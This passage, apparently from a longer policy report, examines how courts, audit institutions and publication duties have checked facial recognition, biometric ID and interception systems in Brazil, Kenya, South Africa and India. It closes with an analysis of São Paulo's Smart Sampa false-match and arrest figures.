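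The São Paulo metro, which the state government owns, was installing a camera system with facial recognition on lines that carried about four million passengers a day. Public defenders and civil-society groups went to court in 2020 to make the company produce its documents. They concluded from these that it had not properly assessed the risks, and sued in March 2022. Within three weeks Judge Cynthia Thomé barred the metro from capturing and processing passengers' faces, though not from using ordinary cameras, because it had not given precise information about how it would store and use the data. The appeal court kept the ban at first but lifted it later in 2022, and the metro then began using the system.

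The order against Smart Sampa, São Paulo city's camera network, lasted a much shorter time. The city planned to choose a supplier for 20,000 cameras by electronic auction on 23 May 2023. City councillor Silvia Ferraro and others brought a citizens' action, and Judge Luis Manuel Fonseca Pires provisionally suspended the auction on 18 May. Brazilian law restricts interim orders against the state in some fields, such as tax credits and civil servants' pay, but he held that this case fell outside those fields and that the auction was too close to wait.

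Pires (2023), in *Decisão-Mandado*, gave two main reasons. The first was the danger of discrimination. He cited a study of 2019 arrests made with facial recognition in Brazil, in which 90 per cent of those arrested were Black. He added that Brazilian courts presume official statements to be legitimate, so a suspect would have to disprove a match backed by the authority of both the state and the technology. The second was the lack of a statute. Congress and the city council were still considering five relevant bills, and Pires argued that a city cannot know which product to buy until a law settles how it may process the data.

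Within days an appeal judge, Paola Lorena, lifted the suspension. A state news agency report carried by the news site J1 Diário quoted her as finding no evidence that video monitoring would reinforce social or racial discrimination. The quoted passage addresses only the first reason, not the second. The city rescheduled the auction for 26 May, three days later than planned.

Pires may have weakened his order by relying so heavily on discrimination. The arrest figure does not show how many matches were wrong or how many Black people the cameras had scanned, so an appeal judge could reasonably call it inconclusive. His use of the LGPD was also open to challenge, because that law excludes processing done exclusively for public security, and the city said this was the system's only purpose. The lack of a statute was a problem even if both arguments failed.

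### Kenya's identity programmes

Kenya's Parliament created the legal basis for Huduma Namba, the national identity programme, in 2018 by amending an older registration law. The amendment allowed the state to collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. In early 2019, two human rights commissions and the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority that has long had trouble getting identity documents, challenged the amendment in the High Court.

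On 1 April 2019 three judges issued an interim order that let registration begin, but only on a voluntary basis. The order barred the state from collecting DNA or GPS coordinates, setting a deadline, refusing services to people who did not register, or sharing the data. The government went ahead without the DNA and GPS data, but it closed registration in May, and officials had pressed people to enrol, so compliance was worse on the points that depended on how thousands of officials behaved.

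The final judgment came on 30 January 2020, eight months after registration had closed. The judges struck down the clauses on DNA and GPS coordinates. They let the rest of the programme continue on condition that the state first put a comprehensive regulatory framework in place. The Data Protection Act had passed two months earlier, but the state had not yet appointed anyone to enforce it.

The government issued regulations that October and launched the Huduma cards on 18 November 2020, two days after the first data commissioner took office. Section 31 of the Act requires an agency to submit an impact assessment 60 days before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The government had not done one. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that brings constitutional cases, asked the High Court to quash the launch.

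The state replied that it had collected the data before the Act existed. Justice Jairus Ngaah rejected this argument on 14 October 2021. He reasoned that the Act gave effect to a privacy right that had been in the constitution since 2010, so the state could not avoid the Act by collecting the data early. He quashed the decision to roll out the cards and ordered the state to do an impact assessment first. The case depended on whether an assessment existed, but the ruling still took 11 months, and the state had issued many cards by then.

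The government then drafted a bill to give Huduma Namba a stronger legal basis, but Parliament did not pass it before the August 2022 election. The new president, William Ruto, dropped the programme. In 2023 his government announced Maisha Namba, which gives each person a number for life and comes with a new identity card.

Katiba Institute sued again, arguing that the state had once more skipped the impact assessment. The High Court suspended the new programme in December 2023 but lifted the order in February 2024. Another judge suspended the programme in July after a different petition, but for only a few weeks. The state has continued to issue the cards.

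These orders were short-lived partly because the new card had replaced the old one. The government argued that a suspension left people without identity documents, which Kenyans need to vote, open a bank account or register a phone. Huduma cards had only supplemented the existing identity card, so Ngaah could stop them without taking away anything essential. Courts find it much harder to stop a new system when the agency has already removed the old one.

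### South Africa's interception law

The state recorded the journalist Sam Sole's phone calls in 2008. He found out only because material from them appeared years later in court papers about Jacob Zuma, the former president. Sole's organisation, the amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism, challenged the interception law in 2017. It won in the High Court in 2019 and in the Constitutional Court on 4 February 2021.

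The challenge covered both warrants to tap individuals and bulk interception, in which the intelligence service collected large volumes of international communications without a warrant for each target. The court found that the law on individual warrants did too little to make the approving judge independent, never required anyone to tell the target afterwards and gave no special protection to journalists and lawyers. The state defended bulk interception by citing a statute that lets the service gather intelligence. The majority held that the statute was too general to authorise this kind of surveillance and declared it unlawful.

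The second finding matters for AI because police forces defend facial recognition by citing similarly general powers. A court that followed the same reasoning would not accept that a duty to prevent crime gives police permission to scan a crowd.

The court gave Parliament 36 months to repair the warrant system and wrote two safeguards into the law for the meantime. Officials had to notify a target within 90 days after the surveillance ended unless a judge allowed a delay, and they had to tell the judge if the target was a journalist or a lawyer. These rules applied without action by Parliament. Parliament worked on an amending bill, but the deadline passed in February 2024 without a new law in force.

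The declaration on bulk interception took effect at once, but outsiders could hardly check whether the service obeyed it. A law signed in 2025 then authorized bulk interception and required a judge to approve it.

### Two Indian challenges without a ruling

In May 2021 police in Hyderabad pulled over S.Q. Masood, a social activist, as he rode his scooter home. The Record's *Meet the man who sued an Indian state over police facial recognition* reports that officers asked him and his father-in-law to take off their masks and photographed them with a tablet. The tablet had TSCOP, an app that can compare a face with the national crime database. The Telangana police have had the app since 2018.

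Masood wrote to the police commissioner to ask what law allowed this and who would see the picture. When he got no answer, the Internet Freedom Foundation helped him draft a legal notice, which he sent on 31 May, according to The Wire's *Telangana HC Issues Notice on PIL Challenging Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The police ignored that too. In December he asked the Telangana High Court to stop the state from using facial recognition in policing, and the court issued notice in January 2022.

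Masood relied mainly on the Puttaswamy test, which first requires that a law authorise the interference, and he had good evidence that this condition was not met. JURIST's *India court directs government to reply to policing and facial recognition technology* reports that when he asked for the legal basis, the government cited only executive instruction.

The police gave a different answer in court about a year later. The commissioner's affidavit relied on the general duty under the criminal procedure code to prevent serious offences, two Acts from 1920 and 2022 on taking the measurements of prisoners and suspects, and a Delhi High Court case about tracing missing children, according to South First's *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance* (2023). None of these clearly covers Masood's photograph. He was not a missing child, and nobody had arrested or convicted him.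 Rahim's later petition makes the same objection to the 2022 Act, which lets the police take measurements only from people in listed groups, such as those under arrest.

MediaNama criticised the affidavit for promising "adequate safeguards" without explaining them, although South First reported that the police said in it that only authorised officers could use the tool and that the system logged their use. The police also denied using the tool covertly or tracking the public. But on 21 December 2022 the same commissioner had told reporters that his force did not use facial recognition at all, because it "amounts to human rights violation".

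The case was still pending in January 2023, and no later ruling is known. In October 2026, nearly five years after the court issued notice, the Telangana police launched a facial-recognition app with more than 980,000 photographs, according to Crow's Nest's *Telangana police launch facial recognition* (2026).

The Supreme Court has moved faster on the Jantar Mantar protest. On 13 August 2026 it agreed to hear Rahim's petition together with earlier ones on the same issue. He asks the court to bar facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament authorises it or, failing that, to require an impact assessment before every deployment. According to the petition, as reported in The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026), the police confirmed in a right-to-information reply that they had never done one.

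On 18 August the police told the court that their system identifies only people with a criminal record for serious offences and does not build profiles of everyone present. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that the police also said they hold those people's biometrics under statutory provisions. That may justify storing the photographs, but it does not provide a legal basis for scanning the crowd, because the software has to analyse a passing face before it can tell whether the person is on the list.

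On 3 November the court issued notice on a plea against facial surveillance at designated protest sites. Jain (2026), in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*, reports that Justice Joymalya Bagchi raised the question in that title. The answer could decide the case, because if people have no reasonable expectation of privacy at a public protest, the police could argue that scanning them does not interfere with a right and needs no special law. Rahim argues in the petition that the software extracts identifiers unique to each person, and that the right to privacy covers this biometric data even when it comes from a face visible in public.

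A parallel petition is before the Delhi High Court, which asked the central government whether any operating procedure governs the surveillance. News Arena India reports that the government had opposed even the issuing of notice and said that the police routinely record protests there to keep order.

### What a judge can check without an engineer

| Case | What was missing | Time to the first order that stopped something | What happened next |
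|---|---|---|---|
| Phone data for IBGE, Brazil | Safeguards in the measure | 7 days after publication | Full court confirmed it; the measure lapsed |
| São Paulo metro | Information on how it would use the data | Within 3 weeks of the suit | Appeal court lifted it the same year |
| Smart Sampa | A statute | 5 days before the auction | Appeal judge lifted it within days |
| Huduma cards, Kenya | An impact assessment | 11 months after the launch | New government replaced the programme |
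| Maisha Namba, Kenya | An impact assessment, according to the petitioners | Within weeks of the pilot | Court lifted it after less than 3 months |
| Bulk interception, South Africa | A statute | More than 2 years, in the High Court | Parliament passed a statute |
| Telangana police | A statute | No order known | Police launched a new app |

In every case where a court stopped something, the main defect was that the agency lacked a statute or document the law required. The judge could see this without knowing how often the software was wrong. The agency could answer such a claim only by producing the statute or document, whereas a claim about accuracy or bias requires the claimant to produce evidence. South Africa's Information Regulator lost its case over exam results because it offered no evidence for its theory about identification.

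The orders that agencies obeyed also concerned a single public act by a known body, such as handing over phone records, holding an auction or launching a card, so everyone could see whether it went ahead. India's Supreme Court said in an interim order in September 2013 that nobody should suffer for lack of an Aadhaar number, but government offices went on demanding one. That order required thousands of officials to change what they did at a counter.

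A missing statute is not enough to get a quick order, though. Masood did not get one, even after the state had practically admitted that it had no statute. The difference may be timing. In São Paulo the auction was five days away, so the judge had a reason to act immediately, and a mistaken order would have delayed the city by only a few days. The Telangana police had used their app for three years when Masood sued, and the court had no date to meet. Seven cases in four legal systems can't prove this, but a claimant who learns of a system before its launch seems to have a much better chance of a quick order than one who learns of it when the police use it on them.

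The test is also easy to pass if a judge checks only that an impact assessment exists, because a bad one will do. Paraná's education secretariat had an assessment, but it was more than two years older than the resolution that made the secretariat's system permanent, and a specialist regulator had to explain what was wrong with it.

### The same system under a new name

The main objection to relying on such orders is that they only delay surveillance, since a government can use them as a list of legal formalities to complete. Kenya's courts stopped Huduma Namba, and two years later another government was launching Maisha Namba. South Africa's highest court declared bulk interception unlawful, and Parliament then made it lawful. The São Paulo cameras needed only a successful appeal.

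The objection is strongest where the agency can supply the missing item on its own. A ministry can write an impact assessment in a few weeks, and the officials who want the system decide what goes in the assessment. A missing statute is harder to supply, because a bill needs a majority, takes time and exposes the plan to public debate. Kenya's Huduma bill did not pass before an election.

A government that relaunches a system under a new statute may be complying with the court, because the legality test exists to make elected representatives decide. The new law must still be proportionate, although deciding that requires a judge to return to the harder evidence. It is better to judge a relaunch by what changed between the two versions. In Kenya, the state lost its power under the 2018 amendment to collect DNA and home coordinates, and the country had a working data-protection regulator by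 the time of Maisha Namba. In South Africa, bulk interception now legally requires a judge's approval, which it did not before. The courts were not responsible for all of these gains, since Kenya's data law was already on its way and an election ended Huduma Namba.

The Kenyan judgments did less for people already in the database. The state had finished collecting data from more than 35 million people in 2019, before the first judgment, and the judgments did not require it to delete that data.

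The wording of an order affects how easily a government can get round it. Ngaah's order concerned Huduma cards, so Katiba Institute had to start again when the name changed. Rahim asks for an order against facial recognition and similar biometric surveillance of people at peaceful assemblies, whatever the product is called. If the court granted it, the police could not get round it by buying different smart glasses. They would have to persuade Parliament, or ask the same court to change the order.

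## Audit institutions and control of spending

Judges are more willing to stop a system before it launches, and a large purchase gives outsiders a date around which to plan a challenge. A police force that wants thousands of new cameras normally has to publish what it will buy, estimate the price and invite bids. An audit institution, a public body that checks government spending, can read those documents. Its authority comes from the use of public money, so it can audit police forces even where they are exempt from data laws.

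### Who the auditors are

India has a Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), and Kenya and South Africa each have an Auditor-General. Brazil has audit courts, which are not part of the judiciary despite their name. One (the TCU) covers federal spending, and others cover spending by states and their municipalities.

| | Who chooses the head or members | Term | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | President, on the government's advice | Six years, or until age 65 | Report to Parliament |
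| Kenya | President, with the National Assembly's approval | Eight years, once only | Report to Parliament |
| South Africa | President, on a recommendation backed by 60 per cent of the National Assembly | Five to ten years, once only | Order a remedy and make a top official repay a loss |
| Brazil, state audit courts | State assembly chooses four members, governor three | Until age 75 | Suspend a tender |

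Long terms make these people hard to remove, but Brazil's method of choosing them puts politicians on the bench. Augustinho Zucchi, the next head of internal discipline at Paraná's audit court, is a former mayor (Felipe, 2026, *Bonilha será presidente do TCE-PR, Zucchi corregedor para 2027 e 2028*).

Audit institutions usually have far more trained staff than data regulators because they must examine public accounts every year, whether or not anyone complains. India's CAG has roughly 40,000 employees, while the country's Data Protection Board has no members. South Africa's Auditor-General charges the bodies it audits, so its income depends less on a single ministry. Few auditors know much about machine learning, but they know how to get files from reluctant departments and compare prices.

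### Reports that come after the event

The CAG's audit of the authority that runs Aadhaar reached Parliament in April 2022 and covered the years up to March 2019. It found that the authority had cancelled more than 475,000 identity numbers as duplicates by November 2019, although its biometric matching was supposed to give each person only one. That was well under one in a thousand of the numbers issued. The audit also found that the authority had no system for analysing why identity checks failed, which mattered more to people who depend on Aadhaar for food or a pension. The CAG could recommend changes but not order them. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was still taking evidence on the authority in 2025, six years after the audited period ended.

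Kenya's Auditor-General audited a newer system sooner, but still too late to stop it. The Social Health Authority, the national health insurer, began work in October 2024 with software whose functions include estimating how much informal workers can afford to pay. In early 2025 the Auditor-General reported that the state did not own or control the system, which cost 104.8 billion shillings, and that the health ministry had procured it without open competition. The government replied that the suppliers had paid for the system themselves and would recover the cost from fees, and the insurer went on using it.

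South Africa's Auditor-General has tried to shorten the delay between spending and audit. In 2020 the office checked emergency Covid spending while departments were still paying it out, and its first report flagged about 30,000 recipients of the new unemployment grant who might not qualify. Audits done this quickly can find errors in time to correct the next month's payments.

Since 2019, if a public body ignores the office's recommendations about a serious irregularity, the office can order a remedy. If the body ignores that order too, the office can make the body's top official personally repay the money lost, whereas a fine on a ministry would not affect that official personally. The law's definition of an irregularity includes substantial harm to the general public, so it could cover an eligibility check that wrongly cut off thousands of families, but the official can only be made to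 repay a financial loss.

That limit matters because a grant paid to someone who doesn't qualify appears in the accounts as a loss, while a grant wrongly refused appears as a saving. Each ration card that Telangana cancelled lowered the state's food bill, whether or not the family qualified for it. An auditor who follows the money will therefore look first for people the software wrongly accepted. Auditors can correct for this by sampling refusals as well. Brazil's TCU did so in an audit of the national social security agency and found that roughly one in ten refusals was wrong, both for staff and for software.

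### The power to suspend a tender

Brazil's constitution allows an audit court to halt an unlawful administrative act, such as a tender. For a signed contract, the legislature acts first, and the audit court decides only if nobody acts within 90 days. The Supreme Federal Court accepted in 2003 that the federal audit court (TCU) can issue precautionary orders, and audit courts now use them against contracts too, without waiting for the legislature. In July 2026 the TCU barred the federal roads agency from carrying out a contract the agency had already signed, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TCU manda suspender contratação de empresa para pavimentação na rodovia BR-153/PR* (2026).

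Paraná's audit court uses the same power routinely. A single member can issue the order, and the full court then decides whether to uphold it. Grupo JML (2025), a company that trains public buyers, reported that a construction company obtained an order after it felt cheated in the bidding for a public square in the town of Andirá. The order also covered any contract already signed, and the full court upheld it unanimously. The court's staff can also start a case, as they did over a bus corridor in Curitiba (Grupo JML, July 2026).

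None of these cases involved AI, which is an advantage for a country with little enforcement capacity. The audit court could deal with a camera tender without creating a new office, training inspectors or waiting for Congress to regulate facial recognition.

### The Paraná camera tender

Olho Vivo is the Paraná security secretariat's camera programme. Its current phase began in December 2025 with software from Pax, a Brazilian start-up. The secretariat then announced an electronic auction for a much larger system, estimated at nearly 581 million reais. The secretariat wanted facial recognition, automatic number plate reading, links between municipal, state and federal databases, and intelligence centres in Curitiba and other cities.

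In early April 2026 Fernando Guimarães, a member of the audit court, suspended the auction. Grupo JML's *TCE-PR suspende pregão de R$ 581 mi por riscos e irregularidades* (2026) reports that one of the court's own inspection units had brought the case. The court could therefore act without a complaint from a victim or supplier.

Some of the inspectors' objections were about people's rights. The plans did not properly govern the handling of sensitive personal data, allowed false matches that no human would review, and had no safeguards on what private suppliers could do with the data. The system could also flag people who stayed in one place for a long time, which the inspectors thought could lead to discrimination.

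The other objections would apply to any purchase. The secretariat had not shown why it needed the system or how it had calculated the quantities, and the new equipment might duplicate what the state already had. The rules on subcontracting were inconsistent. Prices were up to 925 per cent above those of a similar project, or about ten times as high. If the whole tender were overpriced by that much, a fair price would be about 57 million reais, but 925 per cent was only the widest gap, and differences between the projects may explain part of it.

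The inspectors also said that the secretariat had chosen the wrong type of tender. It had used a *pregão*, an auction for standard goods and services that normally goes to the lowest bidder. In such an auction, a facial recognition supplier gets no credit for software that makes fewer false matches. The objection to the tender was therefore also an objection about accuracy, and an auditor could raise it without testing any software.

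The order is harder to challenge because it rests on several grounds. Guimarães relied partly on the LGPD, and Paraná could reply that the law excludes processing done exclusively for public security. The state might win that argument and still lose the case, because the objections about price, need and the type of tender do not depend on data protection. Judge Pires's order against São Paulo's Smart Sampa auction had less other support when an appeal judge rejected his reasoning about discrimination.

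The secretariat had five days to prove that it had stopped the auction. Guimarães's order then had to go to the full court, and it is unclear whether the other members upheld it. If they did, the suspension lasts until the court decides the case.

The order did not affect the existing cameras, and the programme kept growing. At the end of August it had 972 connected cameras, and the secretariat planned to reach 1,500 and extend its facial recognition (Ferreira, 2026, *Olho Vivo ajuda a solucionar 1.885 casos no Paraná*). The longer-term plan is for up to 26,500 cameras, including municipal ones, with 400 million reais of state money (Gazeta do Povo, 2026, *Inteligência artificial na segurança pública avança no Paraná*). The network in August was therefore less than 4 per cent of its planned size, though the audit court may not be the only reason.

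The state credits Olho Vivo with helping to solve 1,885 cases, make about 1,300 arrests and recover 557 vehicles since December 2025. An auditor judging value for money should count these benefits. But the system also reads number plates and searches for dents, stickers, clothes and backpacks, so the totals do not show how much facial recognition contributed. No one can work out the cost of a useful alert without knowing how many alerts were wrong.

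### What a contract can require

Dimas Ramalho, a member of São Paulo's state audit court, has complained that Brazil has no clear rules on how long police should keep facial recognition images, who should independently audit the systems or who is liable for abuse. In *Vigiar e punir, com transparência e responsabilidade*, he asks Congress for a special law. Until Congress passes one, a public body can write many of the same rules into the contract, and an audit court can refuse to let a tender proceed without them.

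The Paraná court did something similar in a smaller case. The municipality of Tijucas do Sul wanted a "digital wall" of street cameras, and in April 2026 the full court unanimously kept the tender suspended until the municipality corrected it (Grupo JML, 2026). The municipality had to set objective criteria for the trial that bidders' equipment must pass, itemise the costs, drop a requirement that shut out some competitors, and state the minimum time for which the system would store images, whereas a privacy rule would limit the maximum. The court was protecting the municipality as a buyer, which might otherwise pay for recordings and find them deleted. It did not consider whether the town should have the cameras.

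An audit access clause would give auditors and any future regulator the right to see the supplier's records, including every alert and what officers did about it. Without one, a supplier can refuse by calling its records a trade secret.

Error limits in contracts work better as a number of false alerts per day than as a percentage. On a network that makes a billion comparisons a day, software that is 99.9999 per cent accurate still sends officers 1,000 false alerts. A limit of ten a day would allow only one false match per 100 million comparisons. The supplier could meet that limit by raising the similarity threshold until the software missed most of the wanted people, so the contract also needs to set a minimum share of suspects that the system must find in a trial.

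Exit rights let the state leave a contract without losing its data or the service. Kenya's government lacks them for its health insurer's system. It depends on that system but does not own it, so it can hardly switch it off when an auditor objects.

All such contract terms depend on the buyer to enforce them, and a police force that likes its cameras has little reason to punish the supplier for searching too many people. Tying payment to a test result helps, because a finance officer then has to ask for the result before releasing the money, and an auditor can later check whether the officer did.

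### Purchases that avoid a tender

São Paulo's state government bought its camera-integration programme, Muralha Paulista, in two steps. The security secretariat hired the state's data-processing company, Prodesp, without a tender, which Brazilian law often permits between public bodies. Prodesp then hired Paladium, the start-up now called Pax, directly. The programme is worth 475 million reais, and the state audit court asked the government to explain the contracting, according to the newspaper O Popular. Goiás, another state, used the same arrangement.

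Another route is to join a price list from another public body's tender. The law allows this because it saves time, but nobody has then asked whether the product and price suit the second buyer. Paraná's audit court questioned a security contract on this ground. The state forensic police's reply to the court (Polícia Científica do Paraná, 2026) shows that the points at issue included the failure to demonstrate savings and the lack of a legal opinion. Audit courts have to find such deals without the help of a public advertisement, but they can still act on them. Paraná's court, for example, suspended a 750,000-real engineering contract that a town had awarded without competition (Grupo JML, *TCE-PR suspende contrato por inexigibilidade em engenharia*, 2026).

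Governments commonly cite emergencies and security to justify bypassing ordinary procurement rules. In 2014, some months after the attack on Nairobi's Westgate shopping centre, Kenya's government gave Safaricom the contract for the police camera network without an open tender. Kenyan procurement law also exempts many purchases under agreements with foreign governments and lenders from its ordinary rules. Vendor finance, as in the health insurance system, has a similar effect because the supplier pays first and the state's costs appear years later as fees.

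The cheapest systems escape spending controls most easily. Brazil waives the tender for purchases of up to a little over 60,000 reais, and that amount could pay for a year's licence for face-matching software to run on cameras a city already owns. When a system is donated, auditors have no price to compare. *Tecnologia contra o crime* (Pickler, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Paraná's incoming security secretary proposed linking shopping centres' cameras to the police network. The state could then watch many more people while buying almost nothing.

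A value-for-money test can favor a harmful system. If Paraná's secretariat had found a supplier at a tenth of the price, its case would have been much stronger, but the public would have faced the same false matches. A legislature could close part of this gap by requiring public bodies to report any new biometric system to the audit institution, whatever it costs and whoever pays. The auditor would then need a standard other than price. In Paraná, the inspectors had to borrow one from a data law that mostly does not apply to the police.

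### The sale of Celepar

Paraná also wants to sell Celepar, the company that stores the state government's health, tax, biometric and police records, and a law of November 2024 authorised the privatisation. The LGPD article that exempts the police also bars a private company from processing an entire public-security database unless the state owns all of the company's capital. Celepar could therefore not lawfully continue doing this after the sale.

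In 2025 the security secretariat tried to solve the problem by moving police data out of Celepar. It hired the Brazilian arm of the Spanish company Indra for 162.4 million reais, a contract the audit court later questioned. Plural's *Data and security management are at risk with the privatization of Celepar* reports that opposition politicians called the result a fake data centre and that state prosecutors opened an investigation. In January 2026 the government said it had ended the contract and would use Serpro, the federal government's IT company. Serpro denied having agreed to this, but the state later hired it.

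The audit court's staff and its members disagreed about how to respond. A substitute member had suspended the sale in September 2025, but in January Durval Amaral, the member in charge of the case, lifted the suspension. By March the inspectors had found no document showing where the police data would go. They asked the court to halt the secretariat's purchases of data storage and processing, and wrote that such data "are not mere records; they are instruments of state power". When the case came up that month, six days before the auction, Zucchi asked for 30 days to study it.

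By then Justice Flávio Dino of the Supreme Federal Court had suspended the auction, on 22 February, after two left-wing parties challenged the 2024 law. He required the state to keep direct control of sensitive systems and to send the ANPD an impact assessment of the transfer. *Toffoli interrompe julgamento que envolve privatização da Celepar* (Moreira, 2026) dates the order to September, but Plural had already described it in March.

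The state government maintains that the sale does not affect its data-protection policy, Brasil de Fato reported. It has also written the assessment and, in March 2026, passed a law on public oversight before, during and after the sale. Justice Alexandre de Moraes found these measures insufficient. According to *Moraes vê riscos na venda da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026), he saw unresolved questions about how the state would separate the databases, organise backups and transfer the systems. The audit court had also discussed some of these questions. Hiring Serpro does not determine who holds the passwords.

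Justice Cristiano Zanin voted to dismiss the case because he thinks it challenges how the government is carrying out the sale, not the law itself. If a majority agrees with him, Dino's conditions will lose their basis, and the audit court will be one of the few bodies left that could impose similar ones. The vote stood at two to one for keeping the conditions when Justice Dias Toffoli paused it on 25 November. He can hold it for up to 90 days, and a new state government takes office in January.

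## Publication duties and outside monitors

A publication duty makes a public body release information without waiting for a request, and an access-to-information law lets people ask for the rest. Journalists, researchers and campaigners then check it. These outside checks are especially useful for police systems, because India's and Brazil's data laws leave regulators little power over the police. Paraná's government publishes how many arrests its Olho Vivo cameras helped to make, but its totals leave out the people the cameras wrongly flagged. São Paulo's city government has published both figures for Smart Sampa.

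### Smart Sampa's figures

The Prefeitura de São Paulo's first report, the *Relatório de Transparência*, covers 21 November 2024 to 21 May 2025, and its second, the *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*, covers 22 May to 22 November 2025. When the software scores a passing face above the similarity threshold, a municipal guard operator compares the images and checks that the national warrant database still lists the person as wanted. A patrol then stops the person. If the officers confirm the match or cannot establish the person's identity, they take the person to a police station, where the police can check fingerprints.

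| Outcome | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Arrested on a valid warrant | 1,153 (92.5%) | 1,198 (89.8%) |
| Freed on the spot | 11 (0.9%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Taken to a station and released | 82 (6.6%) | 129 (9.7%) |
| Released because the warrant was no longer valid | 53 (4.3%) | 88 (6.6%) |
| Released because of an error in the records | 6 (0.5%) | 5 (0.4%) |
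| Released because of a false match | 23 (1.8%) | 36 (2.7%) |

In the second period, about one stop in ten did not end in an arrest, and one in 37 led to a falsely matched person being taken to a police station. These rates describe the software and the operators together. The city does not publish how many alerts the software produced or how many the operators rejected, so outsiders cannot work out how often the software alone is wrong. The false-match figure is a minimum because some of the people officers freed on the spot had shown photo identification that disproved the match.

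Outdated warrants led to more than twice as many needless trips to the station as false matches. Half of the 88 cases in the second period concerned unpaid child support, for which Brazilian courts can briefly jail a debtor. The city blames the state courts, which had not updated the national database. The operator's check cannot catch this error because it uses the same database. The city says officers have to bring the person in so that the police can ask for a correction. But the police at the station discovered the mistake by reading the court file, which someone could do before the patrol leaves, at least when the person isn't wanted for anything dangerous.

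### The threshold rose and the watch-list grew

The city raised the threshold for wanted people from 90 to 92 per cent in early February 2025, partway through the first period. A chart in the first report splits that period's 23 false matches into 17 and six, apparently before and after the change. That would be a fall from about 1.6 a week to 0.4. The higher threshold may not explain the whole fall, because operators also switched to checking only the national warrant database.

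In the second period the threshold stayed at 92 per cent, but false matches returned to about 1.4 a week. The city attributes this to the system's growth. The number of wanted faces rose from about 80,000 to 172,000, and the number of cameras from 21,310 in November 2024 to 40,000 in September 2025. Other things being equal, the number of comparisons rises with both, so it would have roughly quadrupled. Quadrupling the first period's rate of 0.4 false matches a week gives 1.6, close to the actual figure. This check is rough, since it starts from only six cases and the network was growing in both periods, but it suggests that a city can undo the effect of a stricter threshold by adding names and cameras.

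The share of stops that were false matches also rose, from 1.8 to 2.7 per cent. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in seven.

Outsiders can also compare the city's documents with each other. The first report includes the guard's written procedure, approved on 20 May 2025, which still set 90 per cent as the match level at which operators should act. The software should no longer have sent them alerts below 92 per cent, so the mistake may have had no effect. The procedure also sets 80 per cent for missing people, while the report gives 90. A lower threshold makes some sense for missing people, because a false match is less likely to lead to someone being handcuffed.

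### Was anybody jailed by mistake?

Both reports state that nobody was arrested because of a false match. This is true by definition, because the city counts someone as arrested only after the police have confirmed their identity and found a valid warrant, which excludes anyone the software confused with someone else.

AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026) reached a different conclusion from the same documents, reporting that more than 8 per cent of those identified as fugitives and arrested in the first year had to be released because of errors. This matches the combined figures from the two reports, in which 211 of the 2,580 people stopped were taken to a station and then released, including 59 because of false matches and 141 because of outdated warrants.

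AFP also reported that in December 2025 the system confused an 80-year-old retiree with a rapist, and he spent hours under arrest before his release. A month earlier, armed police entered a mental health centre during a therapy session and handcuffed a patient whose warrant turned out to be invalid. The city's security secretary, Orlando Morando, replied that "no one remained imprisoned by mistake". He and AFP agree on the numbers but not on whether hours in custody count as an arrest. The city could narrow the disagreement by publishing how long each person was held, but neither report gives this information.

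The retiree's case came after the period covered by the second report, so it belongs in a third. In October 2026 the Prefeitura de São Paulo still listed only the first two reports on the programme's website, although another six-month period had ended in May.

### What obliges the city to publish

A city decree of 4 July 2024 set up a Management and Transparency Council for Smart Sampa. Under the council's rules, published by the Prefeitura de São Paulo, it approves the databases the programme may use, oversees data confidentiality, and prepares a report for official bodies. That reporting task is the nearest thing to a legal duty behind the programme's reports, whose introductions cite no rule requiring publication and present transparency as the programme's own commitment.

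A duty to send a report to officials is weaker than a duty to publish one, and a mayor can replace a decree without asking the city council. That may be why the reports could stop without visible consequence. A statute that set a date and listed the figures the city must include would be stronger.

### What outsiders did with the figures

The second report lists separately 14 offences that led to one arrest each, such as arson, but puts 595 of the 1,198 arrests under "other". A report by campaigners, which AFP summarised, found that nearly all of the people in this group owed child support. The city promotes the programme as a way to catch criminals, so who is in the largest category matters to its case. Courts have good reason to pursue people who avoid paying child support, but voters might judge a citywide face search differently if they knew this was one of its main uses.

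The reports are much less useful on race. The race field is blank for 592 of the 1,198 people arrested in the second period and for 27 of the 36 false matches. The city says the courts left it out of the warrants. Since the field comes from the warrant, even a completed entry for a false match seems to describe the wanted person, not the passer-by whom officers stopped. So the reports cannot show whether the software errs more often on Black people, the risk that led a judge to briefly suspend the Smart Sampa auction in 2023. Better court records would not fix this, because officers would still have to record the race of each person they stop.

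### Did crime fall?

Bruno Pantaleão and Pablo Nunes tested the programme's main promise in 2025. Nunes coordinates CESeC, the research centre that runs Brazil's Panóptico project. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in places that did not. If robberies fell by 15 per cent in a city with cameras and by 12 per cent in similar cities without them, the estimated effect of the cameras would be a reduction of three percentage points, assuming the cities would otherwise have followed the same trend.

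Breno Monteiro summarises the study in a conference volume edited by Pinto, Guerra and colleagues (2025), *Internet*. The study covered February 2024 to July 2025 and found that the cameras had no statistically significant effect on robberies, thefts, homicides, arrests in the act or arrests on warrants. The result for warrant arrests is surprising, because the cameras led to more than a thousand in each half-year. The police may have caught many of those people anyway, or the extra arrests may have been too few to stand out from normal variation.

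The lack of a significant effect does not rule out a real one. According to the city, the software was first used to look for missing people in February 2024, and its first six months of searching for fugitives began only that November. About half of the study period therefore came before the use most likely to reduce crime. If the researchers treated the whole period alike, a real effect would be harder to detect.

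The city accuses critics of trying to discredit the programme and points to a fall of nearly 15 per cent in robberies in 2025. That figure covers five months that the study does not, but it is a simple before-and-after comparison that does not account for any fall in robberies in places without the cameras. A study covering the period through the end of 2026, with a clear start date for the fugitive searches, would be more informative than either.

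The published numbers also allow a rough estimate of the cost per arrest. Nunes, in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, put the network's cost at 10 million reais a month. Over the six months of the second period, that is about 50,000 reais for each fugitive arrested. This overstates the cost of an arrest, because the network also found 63 missing people and helped the police seize 703 vehicles in the same period.

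### The two trackers

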